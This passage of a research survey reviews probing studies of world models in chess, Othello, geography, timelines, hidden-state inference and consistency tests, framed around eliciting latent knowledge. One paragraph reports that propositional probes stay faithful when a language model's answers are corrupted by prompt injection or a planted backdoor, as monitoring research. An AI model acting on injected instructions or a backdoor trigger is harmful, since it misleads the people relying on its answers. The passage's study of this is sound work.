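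Suppressing one piece's moves does not fully explain that result. It would leave the network with its second choice, which is usually legal on either board. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone. Karvonen's example is a queen moving onto the vacated square, which requires the network to treat that square as empty. The edit also made other pawns less distinct in the probes' output. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength in each position separately, legality rose to about 98%, so some of the earlier errors came from the edit rather than the network.

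Human games also differ from random ones in that some players are better than others. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 after 25 to 35 turns. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network, against 69.3% on an untrained one. The input doesn't include ratings, but a player's skill is useful for predicting moves because strong and weak players choose different ones.

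He then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. From the normal starting position, this raised the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference cut the score to 11.9%. Adding the difference helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that after random moves the network represents the players as weak and continues as weak players would. His probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

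After a random opening, the network could play much better than it did, and its moves did not show that. This is closer to the concern behind ELK than any of the findings about the board. The network is trained to predict the players' next moves, so its estimate of their skill affects its output and can hide what it is able to compute. A board probe would not have revealed this, and Karvonen found it because he thought to look for a representation of skill.

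### The position now

These boards are readable in the sense defined in the earlier table. Linear probes recover them with over 99% accuracy, well above what probes get from untrained networks. For Othello, this is also well above what one can get from the raw moves without simulating captures. Othello-GPT also seems to have only one linear copy of the board at a given layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained a probe after layer 5 that reached 99.4% accuracy, removed the directions it relied on, and trained it again on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. A nonlinear copy, or another copy at a different layer, could still exist.

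The networks also use these boards, though not at every layer. When a piece was deleted from the internal board of Karvonen's 8-layer network at a single layer, 85.5% of moves were legal on the edited board if the deletion was at the fifth layer, but only 42.5% if it was at the last, about the same as with no edit. Othello-GPT also sometimes works without the finished board. From around move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found that the network had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most of the few remaining empty tiles are legal moves, so the network could use a shortcut based on which tiles are empty. Yet editing the board in this phase still left only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcut. Evidence of many local rules in Othello-GPT and adversarial tests of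 chess models bear on whether the board is correct for every history.

Every board probe in these experiments recovers the position after the moves in the input, and the directions for flipped discs concern the latest of those moves. None of the probes reads a position several moves ahead or a reply that the opponent has yet to make. An experimenter can query the network about a hypothetical position by adding a candidate move to the input and running the probe again, but the network then only has to update the board for a move it was given. The predictor in the SmartVault has a harder task, since it receives the vault's actions and must predict what the robber will do.

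## Places, dates, described situations and hidden states in language models

No short program can simulate the world that ordinary text describes, so researchers who probe language models need another source of labels. Geography and history are convenient because databases list the coordinates of tens of thousands of places and the life dates of tens of thousands of people.

### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

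Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They used three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion. They ran each name through a model, saved the activations at the name's last token, and fitted a ridge regression at every layer:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2.$$

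Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name, and the matching row of $Y$ holds its latitude and longitude or its date. The $\lambda$ term penalizes large weights, which limits how much the probe can memorize. The score is $R^2$, measured on names not used to train the probe. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The table gives the scores for activations taken 60% of the way through Llama-2's layers.

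| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
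| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units never scored more than 0.02 higher than the linear one. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

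Gurnee and Tegmark saw a problem with these scores. A linear probe could score well even if the model stored only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The information about where the countries are would then be only in the probe's weights.

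To test for this, they trained probes on data that left out a whole block, such as a country, state or decade, and tested them on that block. They scored each prediction by the fraction of other entities whose predictions fell closer to the true location, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a country raised the average error in that country from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. The error rose much less for dates. Leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures.

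The probes tended to place a country left out of their training data in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them to ours. They add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that don't follow national borders could produce the same result.

The model's scale for time may also differ from the calendar. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. For most of them, the best predictor of the ratings was how far apart the two years are on a logarithmic scale of distance from a reference year, which the researchers fixed at 2025. On that scale 2010 and 2020 are $\log 15 - \log 5 \approx 1.10$ apart, while 1600 and 1610 are $\log 425 - \log 415 \approx 0.02$ apart. Separate embedding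 models, which turn a text into a single vector, also arranged years nonlinearly, and the researchers conclude that the training text itself has this structure.

### What word co-occurrence already provides

If text reflects the layout of places, a probe might recover a map from any good summary of which words appear together. Louwerse and Zwaan showed in *Language encodes geographical information* (2009) that latent semantic analysis, a method that compresses counts of which words occur in which documents, recovers the relative locations of cities. Louwerse and Benesh later extended the idea to Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, but they did not run a co-occurrence baseline on their own data.

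*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran that baseline on the world places and the historical figures, replacing Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector computed from the words it occurs with. A name's representation is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name. Probes on these averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

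The probe can use many small, indirect clues to location. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "Mozambican" and "dengue". Closeness to some of these words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

Two places with the same name get the same averaged word vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, computed from the words around links to each article and from the articles it links with. The table compares the two kinds of vector on the places and people that have an article vector.

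| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, km | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Static Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For dates, the article vectors do almost as well as Llama-2. For places, they match Pythia on $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already tied to the right entity, whereas a language model has to work out the entity from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets.

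Barenholtz argues that most of the language models' advantage comes from sorting places into countries and people into centuries. A predictor that knew only a place's country and always guessed that country's average coordinates would have an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a high $R^2$ on this dataset requires little beyond knowing the country. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. When he left out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average.

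Barenholtz's own supplementary analysis is more favorable to the language models. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlation with true position within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 holds a good deal of information about where places lie within their countries, and most of it is missing from the static vectors he used. The probe trained on the whole world apparently uses its weights mainly to tell countries apart. Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset also suggests that the model holds information about position within a country, since every place in the dataset is in the same country and the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 0.799. But Barenholtz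 did not run his baseline on that dataset, and the US probe could be relying on information about states, much as the world probe relies on information about countries.

A language model therefore has to do better than static vectors of the same entities on a task other than sorting them into familiar groups. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose real location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. Results obtained without a trained probe should be compared with the same baseline. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) draws an axis between a few early and a few late texts, such as State of the Union speeches, and ranks other texts by their position on it. This method recovers meaningful chronological and geographic order from commercial embedding models. It has no large probe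 that could have memorized the answers, but changes in vocabulary over the decades could produce the same ranking.

### Editing a location

Word statistics can explain why a probe can read a location from a model's activations, but not what happens when an experimenter changes those activations. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. The activation of one such neuron in Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When the researchers held this neuron at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted after "was written in 19" for a famous song, film and book. Setting a neuron that tracks location to zero worsened the model's predictions most on climate classifications, and zeroing another did so most on sentences that end in "Europe". These results are suggestive,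 but the decade test covers only three works, and the zeroing results list only the contexts with the largest effects.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited locations more systematically in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Nonlinear probes consistently outperformed linear ones in these models, unlike in Llama-2. In the main test, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence with the country a city is in. The researchers used a probe's gradient to change the activations at the city's last token in layer 12, as in the Othello edits. Changing them for 80 steps to bring the probe's reading closer to the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018. Changing them in the opposite direction lowered it by about 0.50, to almost zero.

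Chen and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model already being near its best, so better coordinates could not help much. That may be right, but the large drop is weak evidence, because eighty steps of increasing a probe's error can push activations far outside their normal range, where any model would fail. A random change of the same size would be the natural control, but they report random changes only for a different test, in which they trained a separate classifier to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. In that test, random noise made no difference, edits towards the true location helped and edits away from it hurt.

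They also used that classifier for a more informative test. They shifted Tokyo's activations until the probe output the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected, but not by enough to change its answer. By comparison, changing one disc in Othello-GPT's internal board nearly always produced the right list of legal moves. Even an edit that changed the classifier's answer would not settle the country question, because a direction that moves a city towards South America may do so by changing which country the model associates with it.

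### From stored facts to the text at hand

Tokyo's location is the same in every document, but the kind of reporter ARC wanted has to answer questions about the present situation, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The model has to build its representation of that situation while it reads.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) uses invented scenes such as "The cup is above the table." It defines a spatial world model as a set of objects with positions in three-dimensional space, with no rules for movement. The dataset combines 61 objects with six relations (above, below, left, right, in front, behind). Linear probes on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters identified the relation almost perfectly.

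The directions that the probes found are also arranged roughly like directions in space. After the researchers reduced them to three dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "right" pointed almost the same way as "diagonally above and right". The average cosine similarity for such sums was 0.993, where 1 means the same direction. In the full activation space, the average was only 0.395. The spatial geometry therefore describes a small part of what the activations hold, and the researchers selected that part because it captures the variation between relations.

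For the causal test, Tehenan and colleagues added a direction to the activations at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the intended relation every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front of" and 5% for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is harder to steer because the phrase takes several tokens.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word, so a direction that only makes the word "above" more likely would pass the test even if it didn't change the scene the model represents. The prompts also contain those words, so a probe could find the relation without any representation of space. A stricter test would ask about something the text leaves unstated. If the cup is above the table and the book is to the left of the cup, then the book is above the table, and an edit that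 moved the cup in the model's representation should change the answer about the book too.

Researchers have had more trouble with situations that change. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used texts that first state the contents of several beakers and then describe changes to them. They trained a probe to recover each beaker's final contents from the activations at the tokens that introduced it. This can work because in the encoders of their models, BART and T5, the activations at early tokens can depend on later tokens.

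In most current language models, a token can draw only on what comes before it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests whether such models gather the whole situation in one place as they read. The texts describe up to seven boxes whose contents change, and probes try to read from the last token which of 100 objects are in each box. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes found no consistent record of all the boxes at that token. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the whole board can be read at the latest move. For a general language model, a reporter may have to combine facts from many tokens itself.

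### Reading out who does what

Collecting facts in this way requires knowing which words belong together. From "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." a probe can easily pick out two names and two countries, but it would find the same ones if Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) solves this with a two-part probe, in which one part recognizes words and the other matches them up.

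They use Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 40 layers, and read its activations at layer 20. The first part is a set of linear probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction for each possible value. It compares the activation at a token with these directions and outputs the value whose direction is closest, or nothing if none is close enough.

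The second part relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt, that activations carry a kind of tag which marks what goes with what. For the $k$-th person and the $k$-th attribute in the text,

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f$ depends on the word ("Alice", "Laos"), and the tag $b$ depends on the pair the word belongs to. When an experimenter swaps the tags of Alice and Bob, the model answers as if the two had swapped countries. Reading the tags without swapping anything requires a matrix $H$ such that $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$.

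Feng and colleagues find $H$ by erasing the tags and looking for changes that restore them. They move the tags of both people to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. This removes the information about who lives where, so the model gives the right country an average probability of 0.5. Next, they nudge the activations of the people along a direction $x$ and those of the countries along a direction $y$, and measure $F(x, y)$, the average probability of the right answer. If $x$ and $y$ match each other as tags, $F$ rises above 0.5. The second derivative of $F$ with respect to $x$ and $y$ gives the matrix $H$. The method needs no labelled examples of tags, and it finds directions that the model uses, because $F$ is computed from the model's answers.

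The reader finds all the names and attributes in a text, then assigns each attribute to the name whose tag matches best. It outputs a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) and WorksAs(Samuel, cleaner). The researchers fitted the word probes on sentences made from simple templates, then tested the complete reader on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the output and the truth divided by the number in either. On these harder texts, the reader's score was within 10% of the score from asking the model directly.

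Feng and colleagues then made the model answer wrongly in three ways. They used a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in the text to do something else; a backdoor, which is a trained-in bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off; and gender bias, where the model answers from a stereotype about an occupation. In all three cases, the propositions were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. The researchers conclude that language models often "encode a faithful world model but decode it unfaithfully".

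This experiment comes close to what people want from ELK, but it doesn't test the hard part of the problem. A person can tell from the passage where Carol lives, so a human simulator would give the same propositions as a direct translator. The experiment shows that a reader trained on honest cases can stay accurate when the model's output is wrong, but not whether that reader would act as a translator or a simulator on facts that people cannot check.

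The output is also limited to a fixed list of relations. The reader infers the relation from the type of attribute, so it reports any country it matches with Carol as the place where she lives. It would probably still produce LivesIn(Carol, Italy) from a text in which Carol has just left Italy. A later paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), finds a subspace for this kind of matching that stays stable when the researchers shuffle the text, and also proposes using it for monitoring. Training a reader to answer free-form questions, which a later section covers, would remove the need for a fixed list.

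### Probabilities over hidden states

The text in all of these experiments either states the fact or, as with Othello moves, fully determines it, but the SmartVault's predictor has to work out from camera footage what is probably happening out of view. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) study this kind of inference in small transformers. They train the transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov process, a random source that is always in one of several states. At each step, the source emits a token and may change state, with probabilities that depend on its current state. The transformers receive only the tokens, not the states.

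The best possible predictor of such a source keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. Let $b$ be the row of these probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

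where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$ at all.

Take a building that is either occupied or empty, and a sensor inside that either clicks or stays quiet each minute. It clicks with probability 0.8 if the building is occupied and 0.2 if it is empty. After each reading, the building switches to the other state with probability 0.1. Let $b$ now stand for the probability that it is occupied. After a click, Bayes' rule gives

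$$p = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)},$$

and after a quiet minute the 0.8 and the 0.2 change places. Allowing for a possible switch, the belief for the next minute is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$, and the forecast probability of a click is $0.2 + 0.6b$. Starting from even odds, the readings click, click, quiet give:

| Reading | Occupied, given the reading ($p$) | Occupied next minute ($b$) | Forecast of a click |
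|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Click | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| Click | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| Quiet | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.528 |

The order of the readings matters. The sequence quiet, click, click contains the same readings but ends with a belief of 0.772 and a forecast of 0.663, because the quiet minute is further in the past and so is weaker evidence about the current state. A network that only counted clicks would give both sequences the same forecast, so a network that predicts well has to do something equivalent to the update.

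Shai and colleagues calculated in advance which belief state each sequence of tokens should lead to, and found that the residual stream represented these states linearly. When a source has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for some sources the reachable points form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. The linear readout recovered even these fractals. Such an intricate pattern is unlikely to appear by accident, and the activations would have to preserve fine differences between histories to reproduce it.

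In the two-state example, a readable belief would be weak evidence by itself. The forecast is $0.2 + 0.6b$, so anyone who knows the forecast can compute the belief, and a probe might be reading the output. With more states, different beliefs can give the same forecast. Consider a source that repeats a, a, b forever and has one hidden state for each place in the cycle. In the first two states the next token is certainly "a", but the token after that is "a" in the first state and "b" in the second. A network that stored only its next-token forecast would represent these two states identically. In *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, a 2024 talk, Shai reports that the belief states found in transformers carry information about the entire future, beyond the next token. This is some evidence that the belief states are separable from the output.

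Shai and colleagues found the geometry in the final layer in some cases and spread over several layers in others. In a follow-up study, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues examined how it forms. In simple settings, the intermediate layers held fractal patterns closely related to, but distinct from, those of an optimal predictor's beliefs. A reporter that read such a layer as if it held the final belief would be somewhat wrong, even if the network's forecasts were nearly perfect.

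Among the experiments on language models and board-game transformers so far, this one comes closest to a predictor that does inference. The network gets only partial observations, infers a quantity that appears nowhere in its input, and uses it to predict what it will observe next. Unlike the SmartVault, these sources run without any actions, so the network can't be used to predict what would happen if the vault locked its door. Labels would also be hard to get for ordinary text, because nobody knows the exact rules that generate it or even has a list of its hidden states. Shai and colleagues knew their source's rules, so they could calculate the correct belief after every token.

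## Whether the recovered models are complete and consistent

A probe's accuracy is an average over the histories in its test set. It can be very high even if the network represents the same position differently depending on how the game reached it, because the probe can learn to give those representations the same label. The rest of the network may still treat them differently. Counting how often a network's top-ranked move is legal has a similar weakness.

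Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model with perfect next-move predictions in every state has recovered the rules of a game. Nearly perfect predictions don't imply that it has nearly recovered them, which they illustrate with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and the only illegal move is to drop one into a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states.

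### Two tests from automata theory

Their tests apply to any domain that can be described by a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule for where each token leads from each state. The Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that for any two different states in a domain's smallest automaton, some sequence of tokens is valid from one state but not the other. That sequence may be many tokens long, so a test of only the next token can miss the difference.

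A town with six junctions is enough to show how the tests work. All streets are one-way and run north (N) or east (E), and every journey starts at junction 1.

| | West side | East side |
|---|---|---|
| North end | 5 | 6 |
| Middle | 3 | 4 |
| South end | 1 | 2 |

The routes EN and NE both end at junction 4, so a network with a correct map should permit the same continuations after either. Vafa and colleagues call the test for this sequence compression. Their other test, sequence distinction, compares routes that end in different places. The only possible next turn from junctions 2 and 4 is north, so looking one turn ahead isn't enough to distinguish them. But a driver can go north twice from junction 2 and only once from junction 4, so a network that distinguishes them should permit NN after E and reject it after EN.

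Another hypothetical network bases its output on only the last turn. After an east turn it permits only north, and after a north turn it permits both directions. It always ranks north first. Its top-ranked turn is legal at four of the five junctions that have an exit. It fails compression because it permits an east turn after EN but not after NE. It also fails distinction because it permits NN after both E and EN.

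To turn this into a score, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be two states, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be sequences that lead to them. The boundary $B(q_1, q_2)$ is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. If $L(s)$ is the set of continuations that the network permits after $s$, then

$$\text{distinction recall} = \frac{|B(q_1,q_2) \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}.$$

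In the town, $B(2,4)$ contains only NN, and the last-turn network scores 0 out of 1. Distinction precision instead measures the share of the differences the network draws that are real. In the compression test, there are no real differences, so any difference the network draws is an error.

A network is counted as permitting a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 0.01. To test compression, the researchers sample 30 continuations after one sequence and check them after the other, and a single mismatch fails the pair. This is strict, because a turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another counts as a failure even though the two predictions are almost identical.

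### Taxi routes, Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and then the turns. One training set contained shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third random walks.

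The networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top-ranked turns were legal, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-path network and 99% of the time in the random-walk network, compared with 10% in an untrained network.

The table gives the results of the new tests and for the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on random legal games. It also includes a detour experiment in which, at each step, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one at the probability shown, then counted how many complete routes or games were still valid.

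| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
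| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed to treat equivalent routes alike half of the time. It scored 100% on this second measure, called compression, when the researchers checked only one turn ahead, so the inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. The algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map contained streets whose direction contradicted their label and streets that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers corrupted routes from the true map until the share of invalid routes matched the network's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the true map of Manhattan, so random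 errors added to routes from a correct map don't explain the network's errors.

The detour results partly reflect the training data. The shortest-path networks' data contained no wrong turns, so these networks may fail after one because they never learned to plan from there. The random-walk network's data included many odd routes, but that network was also larger and trained on about 30 times as many sequences. Model size and the amount of data are unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because the network trained on randomly altered street lengths was as large and had about 31 million sequences, yet its compression precision was only 0.05 and its distinction recall 0.24.

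For Othello, the tests support the earlier findings about the network trained on random games, which passes all of them and is hardly affected by random detours. The championship network's compression score of 0.00 is harder to interpret, because that network predicts what people will play, and two orders of moves that reach the same board may come from players with different habits. Karvonen's chess network estimated players' skill from their moves, which suggests that treating such histories differently can help a network predict human games. Differences between players don't explain illegal moves, however, and with 10% detours only 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal.

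Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit the statements so far. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either pair. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of 0.21 and a distinction recall of 0.56. Compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 across the models. One disagreement among five sampled statements was enough to fail a state. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how consistent current models are.

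### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network could have a consistent model that its usual outputs don't reveal. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore fine-tune a trained network on a new task, using a small dataset whose labels depend only on the supposed state, and examine its predictions for new inputs. They call this method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. If the network generalizes by that state, inputs in the same state should get the same prediction.

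In the simplest version, each state receives a random label of 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune separate copies of the network on 100 such datasets, each with 100 examples. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that input $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. Then

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')].$$

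R-IB measures whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs with different states. Both are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network that always predicts the same label treats inputs with the same state alike, but it also fails to distinguish between different states.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves chose a legal one 99.9% of the time. On small tasks given after that training, however, it scored only 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing states, while a transformer that started the same tasks from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training on Othello moves lowered the score for distinguishing states in all five architectures tested.

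Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Different boards can permit the same moves, and a network trained on random legal games can predict legal next moves without distinguishing between those boards. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. It was also lower for boards with the same legal moves in the other architectures. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

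These scores seem hard to reconcile with linear probes that recover over 99% of Othello tiles. The test's use of random labels may be part of the reason. A network that represents the board tile by tile will give similar predictions for boards that differ in only a tile or two, and D-IB penalizes it for this. Boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in general, which could produce some of the gap between 0.458 and 0.625. Training on moves helped a great deal with ordinary functions of the board, raising the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%. So the networks carry over some information about the board, even though 100 arbitrary labels are not enough to make them generalize by exact position.

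The other main experiment uses planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the positions of the bodies as its only input. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

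The predicted forces were poor. To find out what rule the network was following, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the forces given by a simple nearest-neighbour predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

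This is good evidence that a network can forecast orbits accurately without a general representation of force, but weaker evidence about whether it represents the quantities it needs. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so when the sun barely moves, the orbit contains almost no information about that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, which leaves only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it did no better. Still, a network might predict orbits from ellipses, as Kepler could, without any concept of force. ARC's criteria for knowledge require that a fact matter to the model's loss, and the force may not matter separately from the shape of the orbit.

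The design of the inductive bias probe is as relevant to ELK as its result. An ELK reporter trained on easy cases must generalize according to the true state of the vault. The probe tests for almost exactly this kind of generalization, and in these domains the networks often generalized according to something other than the true state.

### Chess games built to force an illegal move

The tests described so far sample histories at random. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, instead search for histories on which a chess network fails. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history, so one illegal move after such a history shows that the network is unsound.

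An adversary plays white and the network plays black. The adversary may make only legal moves, and it wins if the network replies with an illegal one. Its strongest strategy looks one move ahead and plays the legal move after which the network would give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Other strategies are to play the move to which the network gives the lowest probability, to play the one that most increases a board probe's error, or to play at random.

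Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives, and attacked each from 1,000 openings. Networks trained on the larger datasets made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. None of the networks was sound, and the look-ahead strategy succeeded from 97.2% of openings against the one trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games.

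That figure overstates how often the network made illegal moves, because it also counts cases where the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. Illegal moves account for only 44.5 of the 97.2 percentage points. Many networks also began to fail abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. These are real faults, since a network that tracked only the board would have no reason to fail at move 151, but they are different from losing track of where the pieces are.

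More training data reliably made the networks harder to attack. Training the network on all the legal moves in a position, instead of only the one played, also lengthened the average game against the look-ahead adversary from 51.5 moves to 81.4 on the 10 million random games, but the adversary still succeeded almost every time, partly because of the failures in long games. Training the network to report the board as well as predict moves made little difference.

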